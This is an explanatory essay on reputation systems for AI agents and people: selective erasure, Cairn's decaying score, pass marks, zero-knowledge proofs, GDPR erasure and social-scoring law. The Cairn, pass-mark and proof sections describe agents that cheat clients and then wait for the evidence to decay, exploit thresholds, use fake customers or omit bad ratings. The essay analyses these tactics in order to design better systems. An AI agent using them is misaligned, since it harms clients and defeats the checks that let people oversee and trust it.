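### Letting the rated party choose what to erase

A site that deletes everyone's records on a schedule applies a fixed rule to good and bad acts, but agents who can choose what to delete will delete the bad ones. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) models a seller who can remove a bad act for less than the cost of supplying a good product. In practice, the seller might bribe a customer to withdraw a review or threaten to sue. Future customers see the remaining acts, but not how many are missing or how long the seller has been in business.

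If sellers stay in business long enough, a seller who is willing to delete bad reviews gains almost nothing from a good reputation, even when customers think such sellers are rare. Customers distrust short records because a longtime cheat with only a few good reviews left looks just like an honest newcomer. A long enough record would still win their trust, but building one would take too long to be worthwhile.

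*Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) extends the problem to groups where everyone can erase actions from their own records. Long-lived players then almost never cooperate. A player who defects can delete the act and keep her standing, so she never has anything to lose. She might cooperate to improve her standing, but once it is as high as possible, she has no reason to continue. This is worse than whitewashing, where a cheat must give up her good record along with the bad.

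### Cairn's decaying score

A decaying score gives old acts less and less weight. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe Cairn, a public system where AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. Cairn keeps two numbers for each of them, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, and both start at 1. A rating s between 0 and 1 adds s to α and 1 − s to β, or less if the rater had only weak evidence. Whatever each number has above 1 halves every three days. The score combines them as follows:

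mean = α / (α + β)

n = α + β − 2

confidence = n / (n + 3)

score = confidence × mean + (1 − confidence) × 0.5.

An unrated agent has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of zero. After one rating of 0, the mean is 1/3 and the confidence is 1/4, so the score falls only to 0.458 and a single malicious complaint does limited damage.

Suppose Cairn rated the two translators from the beginning, the human whose first two clients complained and the AI agent whose last two did. If each translator's six jobs were three days apart, the weights of the ratings after the last job are, from oldest to newest, 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The AI agent then has α = 1.47 and β = 2.5.

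| | Human | AI agent | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.67 | 0.67 | – |
| Cairn score after the sixth job | 0.589 | 0.449 | 0.40 |
| Cairn score nine days later, with no new jobs | 0.504 | 0.498 | 0.08 |

The score quickly reflects an AI agent's recent decline, but nine idle days nearly erase the evidence. An agent can therefore cheat, stop working for a week and a half, and look almost like a newcomer without changing its name. This happened in Chard and colleagues' simulations with agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad. Cairn detected 95% of them within the simulated period, and they lost most of their work. Then their bad ratings faded, other agents tried them again, and Cairn detected them again, with more clients harmed in each cycle.

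The three-day half-life suits a tool that other programs use all day. A freelancer who completes two jobs a month, 15 days apart, can never reach a confidence above 0.26, however good the ratings are. By default, Cairn doesn't recommend anything with a confidence below 0.3, so it would always leave this freelancer out. An agent with a hundred ratings a day would reach 0.99. A site that lists both would need to measure decay in jobs instead of days, or use a much longer half-life for people.

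*Deliberative Curation (2026)* proposes a different form of decay for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. It shrinks both numbers in the same proportion, so an inactive agent's average stays the same but becomes less certain. An agent therefore can't improve its average by waiting, even if it is honest and was rated unfairly, though each new rating will count for more.

Cairn keeps every rating in a permanent log, even after the rating has stopped affecting the score, and anyone can look up the ratings behind a score without logging in. A rating may include a description of the task and the rater's reasons. These details help other agents judge whether a complaint was fair, but they can also reveal what the rater was doing for its principal long afterward.

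### Showing less than the whole record

| What clients see | What it hides, and from whom | Abuse it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Almost nothing from anyone | Sellers infer a buyer's limits, and strangers learn about her errands |
| Recent window | Older acts from clients, though the site may keep them | Cheating again once the last offence is out of view |
| Decaying score | Details and dates from clients, if the log is private | Cheating and then waiting |
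| Pass or fail | The score and all details from clients, but not from the site | Cheating until the score is just above the threshold |
| Cryptographic proof of a pass | The score and all details from clients, and possibly from the site | The same, plus omission of bad ratings if the agent chooses what to include |

A pass mark reveals little about the principal, and Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo show that it can also help newcomers and sellers with old complaints. In their model, the best policy is to recommend every seller whose chance of being good exceeds a threshold, without showing buyers how much the recommended sellers differ. Buyers then sometimes try sellers they would have avoided with full information, and their feedback helps later buyers.

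A pass mark gives an agent with a very good record room to cheat. If the pass mark is 95% and the agent has 190 good deals and no bad ones, it can cheat its next ten clients and still pass. A strict pass mark also stops new evidence from coming in. When agents in Chard and colleagues' simulations chose partners at random, Cairn identified consistently bad agents almost perfectly, scoring 1.00 out of 1 on an accuracy measure. When agents refused any partner with a score below 0.5 or a confidence below 0.2, the measure fell to 0.07, because hardly any of them were testing the doubtful partners.

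A site can hide an agent's score from clients, but the site still sees every deal. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, can reduce that exposure. Each client would sign her rating, and a registry would publish a short code computed from the complete list of ratings. The agent could then prove that its ratings match the code and average at least 95%, and a new client could check the proof without seeing the ratings.

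Without the published code, an agent could prove that some of its ratings average 95% and leave out the rest, the kind of selective erasure that destroys cooperation in Pei's models. The proof also can't show whether the ratings are honest, so an agent with fake customers can prove that it has an excellent score. And if clients can set their own thresholds, they can work out the score that the proof was supposed to hide, because seven yes-or-no answers are enough to find a score between 0 and 100 to within a point.

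Riley instead favours a registry of software that an independent body has vetted. Reviewers would check who made an agent, how secure it is and what it does with personal data. The registry would reveal nothing about the principal's deals and could include an agent before its first job. Riley has an interest in the idea because he heads the Data Transfer Initiative, which runs a registry of this kind. Vetting, like other certificates, is also weak evidence of honesty.

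### The right to erasure and permanent ledgers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects living people, so an AI agent has no right to have its record erased. But if the record relates to a human principal whom someone could reasonably identify, it is that person's personal data. This would usually include the history of a personal shopping assistant or of an agent that works for a single freelancer. The record of a large company's agent is normally outside the regulation, except for details about individual employees or clients.

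Under Article 17, a person can demand erasure if, for example, the data are no longer needed for their original purpose, she has withdrawn the consent their use depended on, or their use was unlawful. Exceptions include freedom of expression and legal claims. She therefore can't remove an accurate complaint just because it hurts her business, which limits the selective erasure that Pei warns about. But she has to request erasure, and Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo point out that nobody will ask to have their praise deleted.

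In the best-known European case, from 2014, a Spanish man named Costeja wanted Google to remove a search result that led to a 1998 newspaper notice about the auction of his home over a debt he had since repaid. The European Court of Justice ruled in his favour, but the case concerned only the link, not the newspaper notice itself. A marketplace could likewise stop showing an old complaint but keep it in case of a legal dispute.

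Hiding a public blockchain entry on one website leaves it in every copy of the ledger. Marking a rating as withdrawn, as clients can in the ERC-8004 registries, doesn't remove it either. In draft guidelines from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national data protection authorities, advised against storing personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. A registry can instead keep ratings in an ordinary database and put only a code computed from each one on the ledger. If it adds a secret random number to each rating before computing the code, and later deletes the rating and the number, nobody can practically recover the rating from the code.

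### The ban on social scoring

The EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of social scoring since February 2025, for private companies as well as public authorities. Article 5 covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

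A score that helps clients choose a translation agent based on its earlier translations would normally fall outside this ban, because it rates software and clients use it for the same kind of deal that produced it. The ban could apply if the score is attached to a named principal, as some remedies for whitewashing require. Suppose an AI system combines the haggling, cancellations and complaints of a woman's shopping agent into a score for her, and a landlord uses it to refuse her a flat. Although her agent carried out the deals, the score rates her, and she suffers the consequences in an unrelated setting.

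This is an interpretation, because the Act does not specifically address people rated through their agents. A plain average may also be too simple to count as an AI system. The ban protects people, not companies, so a principal who operates through a company may have less protection than one who uses her own name, even if the same person loses the flat in both cases.
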